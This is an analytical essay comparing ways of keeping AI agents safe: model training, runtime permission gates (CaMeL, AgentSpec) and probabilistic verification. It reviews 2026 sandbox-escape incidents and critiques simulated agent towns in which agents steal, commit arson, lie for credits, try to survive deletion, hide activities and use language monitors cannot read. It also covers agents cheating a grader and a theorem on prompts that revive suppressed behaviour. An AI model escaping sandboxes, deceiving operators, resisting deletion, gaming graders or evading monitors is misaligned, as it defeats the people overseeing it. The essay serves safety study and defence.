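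OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's eventual aim is a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. It acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A safety case could include a formal proof about some component, but most of it would be evidence from tests and operations.

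### Permissions without proofs

The second approach treats the agent as a program that might do anything its permissions allow. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to the "reference monitor" in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks each attempt by a program to use a protected resource, and the program cannot bypass the monitor or change its policy. Runtime gates for agents are reference monitors, whether or not they come with a proof.

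Engineers combine such checks with other standard measures. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. A sandbox limits the damage if the program misbehaves anyway. The software can also wait for a person's approval before taking an irreversible action. This is less demanding than having a person approve every action, which Akkil and colleagues rejected as too slow.

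For the payments agent, the company could write the three conditions in plain code, test them, and ask a manager to approve the first payment to any new supplier. It could also open a separate bank account for the agent, with no overdraft, and put $10,000 in it each morning. If a programming error disabled the gate's daily limit, the agent still could not spend more than the account held. This second, independent limit may protect the company more than a proof about the gate's limit would, because it also works if the agent gets around the gate.

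Ordinary tests can miss errors, because a programmer who forgot about simultaneous requests or negative payments would probably not test for them. But both errors are familiar to people who write financial software, and they have standard remedies that don't involve proofs. The argument for proofs is stronger when the rules interact in ways that an experienced reviewer would not expect.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

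In the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues describe CaMeL, which applies traditional security ideas to agents that read untrusted text. CaMeL splits the agent's work between two language models and uses ordinary software to control both. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay supplier A the amount on the latest invoice.

1. The first model sees the user's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount, pay supplier A that amount.
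2. Ordinary software runs the program step by step.
3. When the program needs the amount, a second model reads the invoice and returns it. The second model has no tools, so it cannot make a payment or send an email.
4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks this record against the security policy and blocks the call if the policy forbids it.

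If the invoice contains an instruction to pay someone else, the second model may read it, but the program still pays supplier A. An attacker could at most influence the amount, and a policy can limit that. Meijer's proposal relies on the same separation, but CaMeL enforces it while the program runs instead of verifying the program first.

The separation makes some tasks harder. A user who writes "do whatever the landlord's email asks" wants the agent to take its instructions from the email, which is what CaMeL is designed to prevent. Somebody also has to write the policies. Solko-Breslin and colleagues note that defences that isolate untrusted inputs from planning, including CaMeL, have reduced common attacks in tests. But they consider such defences heuristic, because without formal enforcement the defences can't guarantee compliance over a whole run.

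### How AgentSpec enforces written rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing an agent's rules. Each rule is triggered by an event, such as an agent preparing to transfer money. Ordinary code then checks a condition, and if it holds, the software enforces the rule by stopping the agent, asking the user, running some other action, or having the language model reconsider.

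In AgentSpec's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The user means their son, but a new colleague might also be named Bob. The transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, asks the user to confirm. AgentSpec applies the rule before the transfer takes effect and adds only milliseconds, not counting the user's time to reply.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes and runs code, using 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. They report that AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe executions. That figure is consistent with these counts if we exclude two categories, totaling 58 cases, in which the agent ran code but did not produce the fault that the instruction called for. The rules flagged 333 of the remaining 364 cases, or 91%.

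The same results contain some evidence for the first approach. In the other 328 cases the agent never ran any code, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model refusing the instruction. For instance, it refused all 30 requests to delete sensitive files, so the rules were never triggered. The model's refusals and the rules together stopped more than either would have alone.

Wang and colleagues reviewed the 333 flagged programs themselves and allowed 58 of them, about one in six, to run because they judged them harmless. In a real deployment, somebody has to do that reviewing. One false alarm a day is tolerable if it takes a minute to dismiss, but an agent that performs thousands of actions would generate too many to review carefully.

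In a second test, an agent controlling a robotic arm received dangerous household instructions. Without AgentSpec, it carried out between 15% and 79% of them in nine of the ten hazard categories, and none in the tenth. With AgentSpec, it carried out none in any category. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a fairly small drop. One of the rules allows the arm to pour water only onto objects on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. This protects laptops without a rule that names them, but it also stops the arm from pouring water onto harmless objects missing from the list.

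Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the near-perfect figures show only that the software enforces a rule once somebody has thought of it. They also asked OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, to write rules from a small sample of cases. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the cases it had not seen. For the robotic arm, 96% of what its rules stopped was hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. A formal proof that AgentSpec evaluates its rules correctly would not have improved these results, because the rules did not cover the missed hazards.

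### The test incidents of 2026

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 provide evidence about both approaches. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in July, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills escaped their sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this one of several such incidents across the sector.

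The OpenAI incident provides little evidence about how well full model-level safeguards and monitoring would have worked, because neither was fully in place. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company deliberately reduced the models' safeguards so that testers could measure the full extent of the cyber risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The incident does expose a weakness of relying on these protections, since a company may leave them off where it most needs them.

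The evidence on permissions without proofs is mixed. OpenAI had controls that should have isolated the models, but the models circumvented them. A sandbox alone was not enough against systems that are good at finding security flaws. Yet the repairs OpenAI describes are ordinary security engineering. It strengthened the isolation of code that models write, removed potentially vulnerable shared services, and reduced standing privileges, meaning access that a program keeps even when it doesn't need it. It also rearranged the network so that breaking into one component should no longer be enough to reach the internet or other internal systems.

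A proof about a runtime gate would probably not have prevented OpenAI's incident on its own, because the models got around the controls. Formally verifying the surrounding software might have helped if it had covered the flawed component, but that is a much larger project than proving that a spending limit holds. Removing an unnecessary service takes less work than proving it secure.

AISI gave agents internet access during evaluations so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and in a small number of runs they used it against real systems. A verified gate would have allowed this if its specification permitted open internet access, and its proof would still have been valid. AISI responded by tightening controls on internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs evaluations. A list of permitted addresses, enforced by ordinary code, would have dealt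 with the problem more directly than a proof.

These incidents support the view that proper set-up comes first, but they do not show that it will be enough, because the repairs are recent and the models keep improving. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, adds that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, while the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. An operator with strong containment and poor detection might not find out that the containment has failed.

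### Bounding the probability of a violation

A middle option accepts uncertainty but puts a mathematical limit on it. Many useful rules depend on facts that software can only estimate. A gate can establish with certainty that a payment is under $2,000, but a rule like "never send confidential documents to outsiders" usually relies on a classifier to judge which documents are confidential, and it will sometimes be wrong.

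The simplest solution is to set a cut-off and treat everything below it as safe. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give an example where this fails. An agent is about to send an outside service a text based on two messages. A classifier gives the first a 45% chance of containing protected information and the second a 25% chance. With a cut-off of 50% for each message, both pass. But the chance that at least one contains protected information could be as high as 70%.

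Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track the probabilities across the agent's whole sequence of actions. They write the security policy in Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules, and use it to work out how sensitive information could spread from file to file. In their main example, an agent uses a tool to redact confidential details from file A, combines the result with file B, and sends the combined file to an outside supplier. There is a 90% chance that A is sensitive, a 20% chance that B is, and a 10% chance that the redaction tool fails. The combined file is sensitive if A was sensitive and the redaction failed, or if B was sensitive.

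If the three events are independent, the calculation is:

- The chance that sensitive details from A survive is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
- The chance that they survive or B is sensitive is 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272, or 27.2%.

But the events might not be independent. The tool may fail on exactly the kind of detail A contains, which would raise the first figure to 0.1, the tool's full failure rate. The two risks may also never overlap, so nothing needs subtracting. The worst case is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, or 30%. If the company blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more, it will block the file under the worst-case calculation but allow it under the one that assumes independence.

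The general method, distributionally robust optimisation, finds the highest probability of a violation that is consistent with what the company knows, however the events are connected. Repeated checks call for the same caution. If a redaction tool misses a name the first time, it will probably miss it again when run on the same file. Multiplying a 10% failure rate by itself would suggest a 1% risk, when the real risk may still be 10%.

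An exact calculation has to consider every combination of true and false facts. The number of combinations doubles with each added fact, reaching about a trillion at forty facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. They prove that its answer is never below the true worst case, so it can block an action unnecessarily but cannot make a risky one look safer than the exact calculation would.

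They tested the method on sequences of agent actions from two benchmarks, at risk thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%. The method blocked every action that the exact calculation would have blocked, and at least 98% of its decisions to block were correct by the same standard. A sampling method that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of the risky actions on one benchmark and 79% to 92% on the other. The new method took an average of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per case, which is much slower than a simple permission check but fast enough for many office tasks.

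These figures measure the accuracy of the approximation, not how often real agents leak data. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the classifier and redaction probabilities at random and left out the cases that were too complex for the exact calculation. In practice, a company would have to measure its tools' failure rates. If a redaction tool made no errors in 1,000 trials, the standard formula the researchers recommend would put its failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

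That bound is valid only if an attacker cannot make the tool fail more often. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume this, and suggest that the tool might receive only trusted inputs or might be trained to be robust. If an agent reads emails from strangers, the assumption needs separate evidence.

The guarantee also weakens over long runs, which concern Emergence AI most. Suppose an agent uses the redaction tool, with its failure rate of up to 0.3%, on 334 sensitive files and combines the results into one report. If nothing is known about how the failures are connected, the worst-case risk is the sum of the individual risks, and 334 × 0.3% is just over 100%. That bound is still correct, but it no longer helps the company decide. Information about how the failures are related can improve it. Otherwise the software may have to ask a person for approval, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that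 people who receive too many such requests stop considering them carefully.

### Where the three positions differ

The rival views have more in common than the strong version of Emergence AI's claim suggests. The laboratories use sandboxes, AgentSpec can prompt a language model to reconsider, and Emergence AI advises companies to monitor their agents. The disputes are mainly about how much a company can rely on each protection and when a proof is worth the effort.

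| Point | Agreed or disputed |
|---|---|
| Training does not guarantee that an agent will keep to its rules. | Agreed |
| Software outside the model should limit what an agent can reach, and operators should watch what it does. | Agreed |
| Does Emergence World show that model-level safeguards fail over long runs? | Disputed. If it does not, better training and monitoring may be enough for many uses. |
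| Do the impossibility theorems rule out adequate model-level safeguards? | Disputed. They may rule out only perfect ones. |
| Can companies write down the rules that matter in finance and telecoms, and prove that a gate enforces them? | Disputed. Where they cannot, a person or a model has to use judgement. |
| Do proofs hold for robots, drones and vehicles? | Disputed. The answer depends on how well the mathematics describes the physical world. |

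## Does the simulation show that model-level safeguards fail?

Nitta argues that no amount of model-level guardrails will keep agents predictable. The main evidence is the five simulated towns, which differed only in the models behind the agents.

### How the towns worked

Each town had ten agents and more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. The towns used New York's time and weather, and agents could read live news and search the internet. Agents had 120 or more tools for actions including voting, blogging, paying, hugging, theft and arson. Each agent also had a stored record of events, a diary and notes on its relationships, so events from the first day could still influence it two weeks later.

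The agents had no common goal, but they had to stay alive. Each agent's energy fell constantly, and the agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three. An agent could earn more by presenting its recent achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved grants. It could also ask for gifts or steal. With 70% approval, the agents could pass laws, punish an agent or remove it from the town.

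In the blog version of the study, Akkil and colleagues give these results:

| Town | Recorded crimes | Survivors (of 10) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | Agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | All agents died within about four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Crimes were still rising at the end |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | Agents neglected to keep themselves alive and died within seven days |
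| Mixed | 352 | 3 | Crimes rose steeply, then stopped when seven agents had died |

A crime here is a punch, a theft or an act of arson that succeeded. Threats, lies and failed attempts do not count.

The crime totals are hard to compare because the towns lasted for different lengths of time. The Grok town recorded 183 crimes in about four days and the Gemini town 683 in 15, which is roughly 46 a day in both. Yet every Grok agent died and every Gemini agent survived, so the crime rate alone can't explain why the Grok town collapsed. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime because its agents did very little of anything, and a company couldn't use agents that inactive for customer service.

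In the mixed town, the count stopped rising around 8 April. The deaths of seven agents are a simpler explanation than the technical paper's suggestion that the behaviour had ended on its own or that the agents had developed some restraint. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, had committed most of the crimes. Verdict reports that one agent in this town voted to remove itself and its partner, and the company's blog post calls this the Mira-Flora case. If the vote removed both of them, the town lost its two main offenders, and the count could have stopped rising without any change in the remaining agents.

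### Whether behaviour got worse over time

Emergence AI's argument depends on agents drifting, so that a model that passes a short test fails a long one. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, published in September, reports the researchers' explanation that the models turned to crime because they had plenty of time to develop distinct personalities.

That explanation does not fit the Grok town. According to the logs that Akkil and colleagues reproduce, the first punch came within hours of the start, and the first theft in the same chain of events came 73 minutes after that. Five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day, so an ordinary one-day test would have found the problem.

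It does not fit the Gemini town well either. Agents there completed crimes at a nearly constant rate from beginning to end. The researchers also had a language model look for violations of any kind in all 70,489 logged actions. The model flagged about 36 actions a day in the Gemini town during the first week and about 77 a day after that. But these flags include failed attempts and passages in which an agent only mentions a crime, and the agents had more past crimes to mention as time went on.

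The Claude town has the clearest change over time. The same search flagged nothing there for nine days, then began to flag lies on 7 April. An agent would tell several others that it had no credits left and was about to shut down, and ask each for one credit. The town's ledger showed that it still had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 of these frauds, more than in any other town. Another 11 flags came from two experiments in which Claude agents openly planned to spread false claims and measure the reaction.

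The figure of 18 overstates how often the agents lied. The researchers count one lie sent to five agents as five violations, and they estimate that all 29 flags came from about six episodes. But the search could have missed some lies, because it covered only the first 300 characters of each action's details, and software errors left out up to 200 of the Claude town's actions.

These lies are better evidence for Emergence AI's concern than the fires are. A company that had tested the Claude agents for a week would have found no crimes or deception and concluded that the agents were honest. The lies are also evidence against the researchers' hope of predicting a town's course from its first week. They offer less support for formally verified guardrails, because a gate on payments would have allowed the gifts.

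### What the agents were told

Nitta said models become unpredictable "even when given strict rules". Akkil and colleagues say in the paper's main text that bans on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding appeared in the town's constitution, the prompt and the tool descriptions. These texts, reproduced in the appendix, are less strict than the main text suggests.

The constitution's five articles cover amendments, civic duties, contribution to the town, changes of identity and the credit economy, and none of them bans any of the five offences. The prompt calls violence criminal and theft illegal. Only the description of the arson tool prohibits arson. No rule in the appendix forbids deception or hoarding, and the paper contradicts itself on deception, since it elsewhere lists lying among acts that "break no explicitly prohibited rule". The Claude agents' frauds were dishonest, but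 as far as these texts show, they broke no rules.

The prompt gave agents reasons to break the rules that did exist. Every agent had a need called influence, which fell over time. The prompt listed ways to restore it, such as writing a good blog post or getting a proposal passed. It also said an agent could "assert social dominance through physical interactions", and gave punching and intimidation as examples alongside kissing and hugging. The next sentence in the same paragraph said that physical violence was criminal.

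The wording on theft reads more like a warning about risk than a ban. The prompt told agents that stealing was "not recommended", illegal and risky, and could damage their relationships if they were caught. A successful theft took all the victim's credits, up to ten. Agents started with only three and needed credits to live. The arson tool's description called arson an extreme criminal act, then added "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model playing a vengeful character could reasonably read that as permission.

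The job descriptions pushed some agents further. Anchor, the town's conflict mediator, was told to "manufacture productive conflict", if necessary through physical confrontations. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was to "take what you can". Flora, who managed resources, could use them to "destabilize rivals". Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. That is sensible in a study of how models differ, but it makes the towns a poor test of whether clear rules work.

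The blog post also presents some behaviour as unprompted that the agents' instructions had encouraged. It says Mira began to treat the human operators as experimental subjects although nobody had explicitly programmed this, but Mira's job was to run social experiments and influence behaviour. The post also reports that agents recognised the existence of other worlds and tried to interact with them. Every agent's prompt had mentioned many secrets to uncover "in Emergence World and beyond".

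Emergence AI could reply that real prompts contain conflicts too. A company may tell a sales agent to meet a monthly target and never to mislead a customer, and under pressure the two instructions will conflict. This is a fair point, but it suggests that companies should first write better instructions, and the study did not test how much those would help.

The other reply is that the Claude agents read exactly the same texts and committed no crimes, so the prompts did not force any agent to steal or set fires. This is true, but it is better evidence that model-level safeguards work than that they fail. Ten agents went 15 days without a punch, a theft or a fire, despite texts that encouraged them to misbehave. If the only difference was their model, then what developers do inside the model has a large effect on how agents behave.

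### Whether safe agents turn bad in mixed company

One of the two Claude agents in the mixed town, Kade, made one threat and committed two thefts in 4,122 actions. The other, Lovely, broke no rules. The blog post and Verdict nevertheless both describe Claude agents, in the plural, taking up intimidation and theft.

Kade outlived most of the town, but its only violations in the whole run were threatening Flora and then stealing from it. Flora had been setting fire to buildings since day 4, and by day 10 had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice.

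Akkil and colleagues present this as a case of normative drift. It is one in the literal sense, because a neighbour's behaviour changed how closely Kade followed the rules. The blog post also suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, but Kade stole only from the arsonist, in retaliation, and then stopped. An agent that had learned to steal would probably have stolen from others too, and kept doing so. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude town, so the comparison with that town cannot separate the influence of unsafe peers from the effect of provocation.

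The violation counts are also very small. In the Claude town, which was the shorter run, Kade took 1,826 actions without a violation. If its true rate had been the same in both towns, it would have had about a 26% chance of a clean record there. Comparing the mixed town's two Claude agents with the whole Claude town gives a stronger result. If the other nine agents in the Claude town were about as active as Kade, all ten took about 18,000 actions, and at the mixed town's rate they would have committed six or seven violations instead of none. But the three violations in the mixed town all came from one quarrel. If they are counted as one event, the chance of seeing none in the Claude town is about 11%, which is too high to rule out luck.

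A company still couldn't excuse what Kade did. It wouldn't accept a payments agent that took money from a supplier because the supplier had cheated the agent first. The case shows that the model could still take a forbidden action after training, if provoked in the right way. Together, the two Claude agents broke a rule about once in 2,700 actions. At that rate, a fleet performing 100,000 actions a day would commit about 37 violations daily.

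The other agents in the mixed town complicate the picture. The table adds up the violations that the paper lists for each of them:

| Agent | Job | Model | Violations | Share of its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Resource strategist | Gemini | 114 | 7.8% |
| Mira | Behaviour analyst | Gemini | 102 | 3.1% |
| Blackbox | Intelligence specialist | Grok | 9 | 1.4% |
| Horizon | World explorer | GPT-5-mini | 4 | 2.0% |
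| Kade | Risk researcher | Claude | 3 | 0.07% |
| Anchor | Conflict mediator | Gemini | 3 | 0.6% |
| Spark | Innovation leader | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0.1% |
| Anvil | Capability architect | Grok | 1 | 0.2% |
| Genome | Agent scientist | Grok | 0 | 0% |
| Lovely | Community anchor | Claude | 0 | 0% |

Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations, or 91%. Among their neighbours, the Grok agents' violation rate fell from 4.6% in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one, the Gemini agents' rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, and the GPT-5-mini agents' rate hardly changed. If bad behaviour spread easily, these rates should have risen.

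Akkil and colleagues say the Grok agents improved because a "low-violation majority" surrounded them. In the same section, they admire the Claude pair for continuing its research amid a "high-violation majority". Each description has some basis, because most of the ten agents rarely broke rules while the town as a whole had hundreds of violations. But if the same neighbours can explain why one model got better and another got worse, they could explain almost any result.

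The jobs may explain part of the Grok result. Grok did all ten jobs in the Grok town, including that of the mediator who was told to provoke conflict, but only three in the mixed town. A fair comparison would look only at Blackbox, Anvil and Genome in both towns, which the published logs should make possible. But the job descriptions don't explain everything, because Anchor had the most combative instructions and committed only three violations.

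The researchers confirmed no lies by the two Claude agents in the mixed town, compared with 18 fraudulent messages in the Claude town. With so few agents and episodes, this difference may be due to chance. But it is no weaker as evidence than the case for contamination, and it suggests the opposite conclusion.

A Google DeepMind study, described in the newsletter Import AI (2026), provides better evidence that rule-breaking can spread between agents. One of 100 agents working on mathematics problems found a way to cheat the automatic grader, and the trick spread through the group within 27 minutes. The agents shared a library and were competing with each other, so they had both a means to copy the trick and a reason to use it.

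### Missing runs and mismatched counts

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and published the figures for one run they considered representative. They report that the numbers varied between runs but that the general character of each town stayed the same. They do not say how much the numbers varied. This hardly matters for the Gemini town, since 500 crimes would support the same conclusion as 683. But it matters a great deal for Kade, because the strength of the evidence for contamination depends on how often the Claude agents broke rules in the other mixed runs. The company could settle this by publishing the counts for those runs.

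Some of the published counts do not match. The blog post gives 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent gives 237 violations. Differing definitions don't explain the gap, because the violations include Kade's threat, which the definition of a crime leaves out, so the violation count should be the larger one. The same breakdown lists 28 acts of arson by Flora, while an appendix lists 56, but using the higher figure would raise the total only to 265. Even if other agents committed all the missing crimes, Flora and Mira would still be responsible for most of the total, though their share would fall from 91% to 61%.

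The paper also contains smaller errors. It reports 12 confirmed deceptions in the mixed town, but attributes ten to Gemini agents and three to Grok agents, which makes 13. It labels the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction without governance", a category that it defines as requiring an intact population, though all ten agents had died. A second team would catch errors like these. They do not change the broad differences between the towns, but they are a reason not to rely on differences of a few violations.

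The researchers also used cheaper versions of the models because running ten agents for two weeks was expensive. The Grok town ran on a variant that does not reason before it answers. The researchers say that the companies' flagship models might behave differently and that they did not measure this. This seriously limits the simulation as evidence for what models can never do, because a test of whether training can make an agent reliable should include the most reliable agents available.

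Akkil and colleagues acknowledge the single runs and the cheaper models, and their refusal to make causal claims fits those limits.

### Nitta's reply on controls

Mishra asked Nitta how anyone could know that the differences came from the models rather than the prompts, tools, memory or surroundings. Nitta answered that the company had held everything but the model constant, and he said this gave it a strong basis for saying that the model played a major role. He conceded that the other factors matter too.

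This answer is convincing about the differences between the four single-model towns, subject to the missing runs. The Grok and Claude towns differed far too much for chance to be a likely explanation. But because the prompt was the same in every town, the experiment cannot show how much crime the prompt caused. If clearer rules would have cut the Gemini town's crimes from 683 to 20, for example, the experiment could not have detected it. To measure the prompt's effect, the researchers would have had to change the prompt and keep the model the same.

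The reply also fits poorly with Nitta's conclusion. He says the model had a profound effect on how each town turned out. A model's training is a model-level safeguard, so the model's large effect is a reason to expect better training to help. This does not show that training can ever be good enough, but it makes the "no amount" claim harder to defend.

### What the towns left out

The researchers did not test a formally verified guardrail in any town. The only runtime gates were simple ones, like the town-hall voting rule, and none of them covered the crimes. Agents could punch, steal and burn whenever they were close enough to the target. The researchers also did not compare towns with and without a gate on arson.

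The towns also lacked the monitoring that AI laboratories combine with training. Software agents administered the votes and reviewed blog posts and code, but no overseer was in place to stop a resident that set fire to buildings. According to the blog post, such monitoring might be too slow because agent societies can collapse suddenly. Flora's campaign developed more slowly, burning three buildings on day 4 and twelve on day 12, so an operator would have had a week to notice. The technical paper is more hopeful. According to it, trouble was visible early enough to be a target for intervention.

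A monitor would have had more difficulty catching the Claude agents' lies, because each message looked plausible unless checked against the ledger. But the researchers found the frauds afterwards by comparing messages with balances, and software could make the same comparison every hour.

### How the press read the study

Much of the coverage treated the study as a safety ranking. Fortune's report, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), ran under a headline that called Claude the safest. According to the paper, the study was not designed to rank models. A ranking would also mislead, because Claude did best on crime but worst on confirmed lies.

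Other accounts left out the differences between the towns. Shaastra (2026), a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, reported chaos in all five. In the Claude town, however, all ten agents survived, committed no recorded crimes and added 32 articles to their constitution. If anything, the town was too orderly, and Akkil and colleagues suspect that its agents approved proposals without much thought. A reader who believed that every town was chaotic would find the strong version of Emergence AI's claim far more persuasive than the data justify.

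### The second season

Emergence AI published results from a second simulation, Emergence World 2, in September 2026. 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese news item based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes seven identical worlds that ran for 16 days, each on different AI models. But Fernández de Lis (2026), in El País's *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, reports eight models, and El Día's *Agentes de IA crean un lenguaje propio y complican el control humano* reports eight worlds.

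This time the researchers staged shocks, including phishing attacks and false information. According to 华尔街见闻, agents in one scenario accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When agents believed that people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion. They also tried to hide some of their activities.

Staged attacks make the second season more relevant to business than the first. A company's agents will receive fraudulent emails, and the company needs to know whether one deceived agent will mislead the rest. But a gate that checked only whether the agents had voted properly would have allowed the vote to kill, because the fault was in what the agents believed.

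Most press attention went to the agents' language. Fernández de Lis reports that up to half of all messages in some worlds were indecipherable. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a commentary that draws on Guardian reporting, gives the example of "the ledger remembers". An agent running on a Mistral model used the phrase to warn others that the town kept a record of their actions. Agents later used it more than 5,000 times, though nobody had taught it to them.

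Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang and new language at King's College London, read the transcripts for the Guardian and compared them to James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* and the novels of Flann O'Brien. He found a mixture of poetic and technical language and ordinary metaphor, which sounds more like slang than a code. SmarterArticles argues that most of the conclusions people drew from the story were wrong. People who work together also develop shorthand that outsiders can't follow, usually without meaning to exclude anyone, so the agents may not have invented the language to shut humans out, as the El País headline claims.

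Whatever the cause, unreadable messages are a problem for anyone who relies on monitoring. According to SmarterArticles, Nitta said that observability is not the same as understandability. A company can log every word its agents exchange and still not know what they are planning. This is a good argument for runtime gates, with or without proofs, because the gates do not depend on understanding the conversation.

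The second season did not test formally verified guardrails either. If the worlds differed only in their models, as 华尔街见闻 reports, no world had a guardrail that the others lacked.

### What would test the claim

The simulation supports the weak version of Emergence AI's claim, that model-level safeguards are useful but guarantee nothing. Three of the four models committed crimes in their own towns. The fourth committed none in its own town, but it lied for credits in the second week, and one of its agents stole after being provoked in the mixed town. These results give operators good reason to want limits outside the model. The simulation gives no real support to the strong version, that such safeguards cannot be adequate however good they become, because the rules were ambiguous, the models were not the best available, and the best performer had a nearly clean record under conditions that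 encouraged crime.

A better experiment would keep the town and vary the protections, with several models in each version:

| Version | Rules in the prompt | Protection outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | The original texts | None |
| B | Clear bans, and no reward for breaking them | None |
| C | As in B | A monitor that can pause an agent |
| D | As in B | An ordinary gate, tested in the usual way |
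| E | As in B | A verified guardrail |

The difference between A and B would show how much of the crime came from the prompts. Versions B and C would test the AI laboratories' approach fairly if they included flagship models. The difference between D and E would measure what the proof adds, which no experiment in Emergence World has measured yet.

The agents should have tools with both legitimate and harmful uses, such as demolishing a building or moving money from a shared account, so that a gate has to tell the cases apart. Removing the arson tool would end arson in any town, so there is no need to test that. Two gates that enforced the same rules without mistakes would give identical results, so the comparison of D with E depends on how many mistakes the ordinary gate contains. Separate teams should therefore build the two gates on equal budgets, and attackers should try to get past both.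 The researchers would have to count the useful work that agents completed as well as the harm they did, because a gate that blocked everything would otherwise score best.

They would also need many more runs. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single run without a crime is compatible with a model that commits crimes in up to 95% of its runs. Thirty such runs would lower that limit to about 10%.

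Even this would be far too little for a bank. If none of the 70,489 actions in the first five towns had involved a violation, the true violation rate could still have been as high as one in 23,000. To show that a safeguard fails less than once in ten million actions, researchers would need about 30 million actions without a failure, more than 400 times as many as those towns produced. A simulation of this kind can compare protections and quickly expose a bad one, but it cannot establish that an agent is reliable enough to run a payment network, or that no future model will be.

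## Do the impossibility theorems rule out model-level safeguards?

Emergence AI's case draws on three theoretical papers about the limits of training and filtering, as well as on the simulated towns. Akkil and colleagues infer from the papers that no combination of training and filtering can guarantee the safety of a capable general-purpose model. Each paper proves something narrower, and the differences matter to a company deciding how far to trust its agents.

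### Drawing out a rare behaviour

Safety training can make a bad behaviour very unlikely without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions a long enough prompt will bring the behaviour back. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved:

*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

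*P* is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, and *P*₋ and *P*₊ are the text's probabilities under the ill-behaved and well-behaved sources. The weight α is the ill-behaved source's share before any prompt, and training lowers it. Each sentence has a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

The theorem has two conditions. The ill-behaved source must keep an average score of γ or lower, where γ is negative, whatever prompt it receives. Its text must also stay recognisable, so that each new sentence it writes is more probable under *P*₋ than under *P*₊, by a factor that averages more than *e*ᵝ on a logarithmic scale. If both conditions hold, then for any small margin ε some prompt will bring the model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs no more than this many sentences:

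(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof works like Bayes' rule for revising odds. A model continuing a text gives more weight to whichever source was more likely to have written it. If the prompt consists of sentences typical of the ill-behaved source, each one raises the odds on that source, until that source dominates what the model writes next.

Suppose the ill-behaved source starts with odds of one in a million and each sentence multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.7. After ten sentences the odds are about 1 to 45, and after 14 they are slightly better than even. If better training cut the starting odds to one in a billion, an attacker would need only seven more sentences. The theorem requires more than even odds, so its bound is a little longer, about 18 sentences with β = 1 and ε = 0.1.

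These numbers are invented, but Wolf and colleagues also estimated real ones for Meta's Llama models. Their ranges imply that one to six sentences would reach even odds. In an experiment with Llama 2, the estimate was three sentences, close to the length at which the model began to behave badly. They could not extract the ill-behaved source from the model, so they used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly. They also found a hint that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish from good behaviour. That would shorten the prompt an attacker needs, but they leave this as a conjecture.

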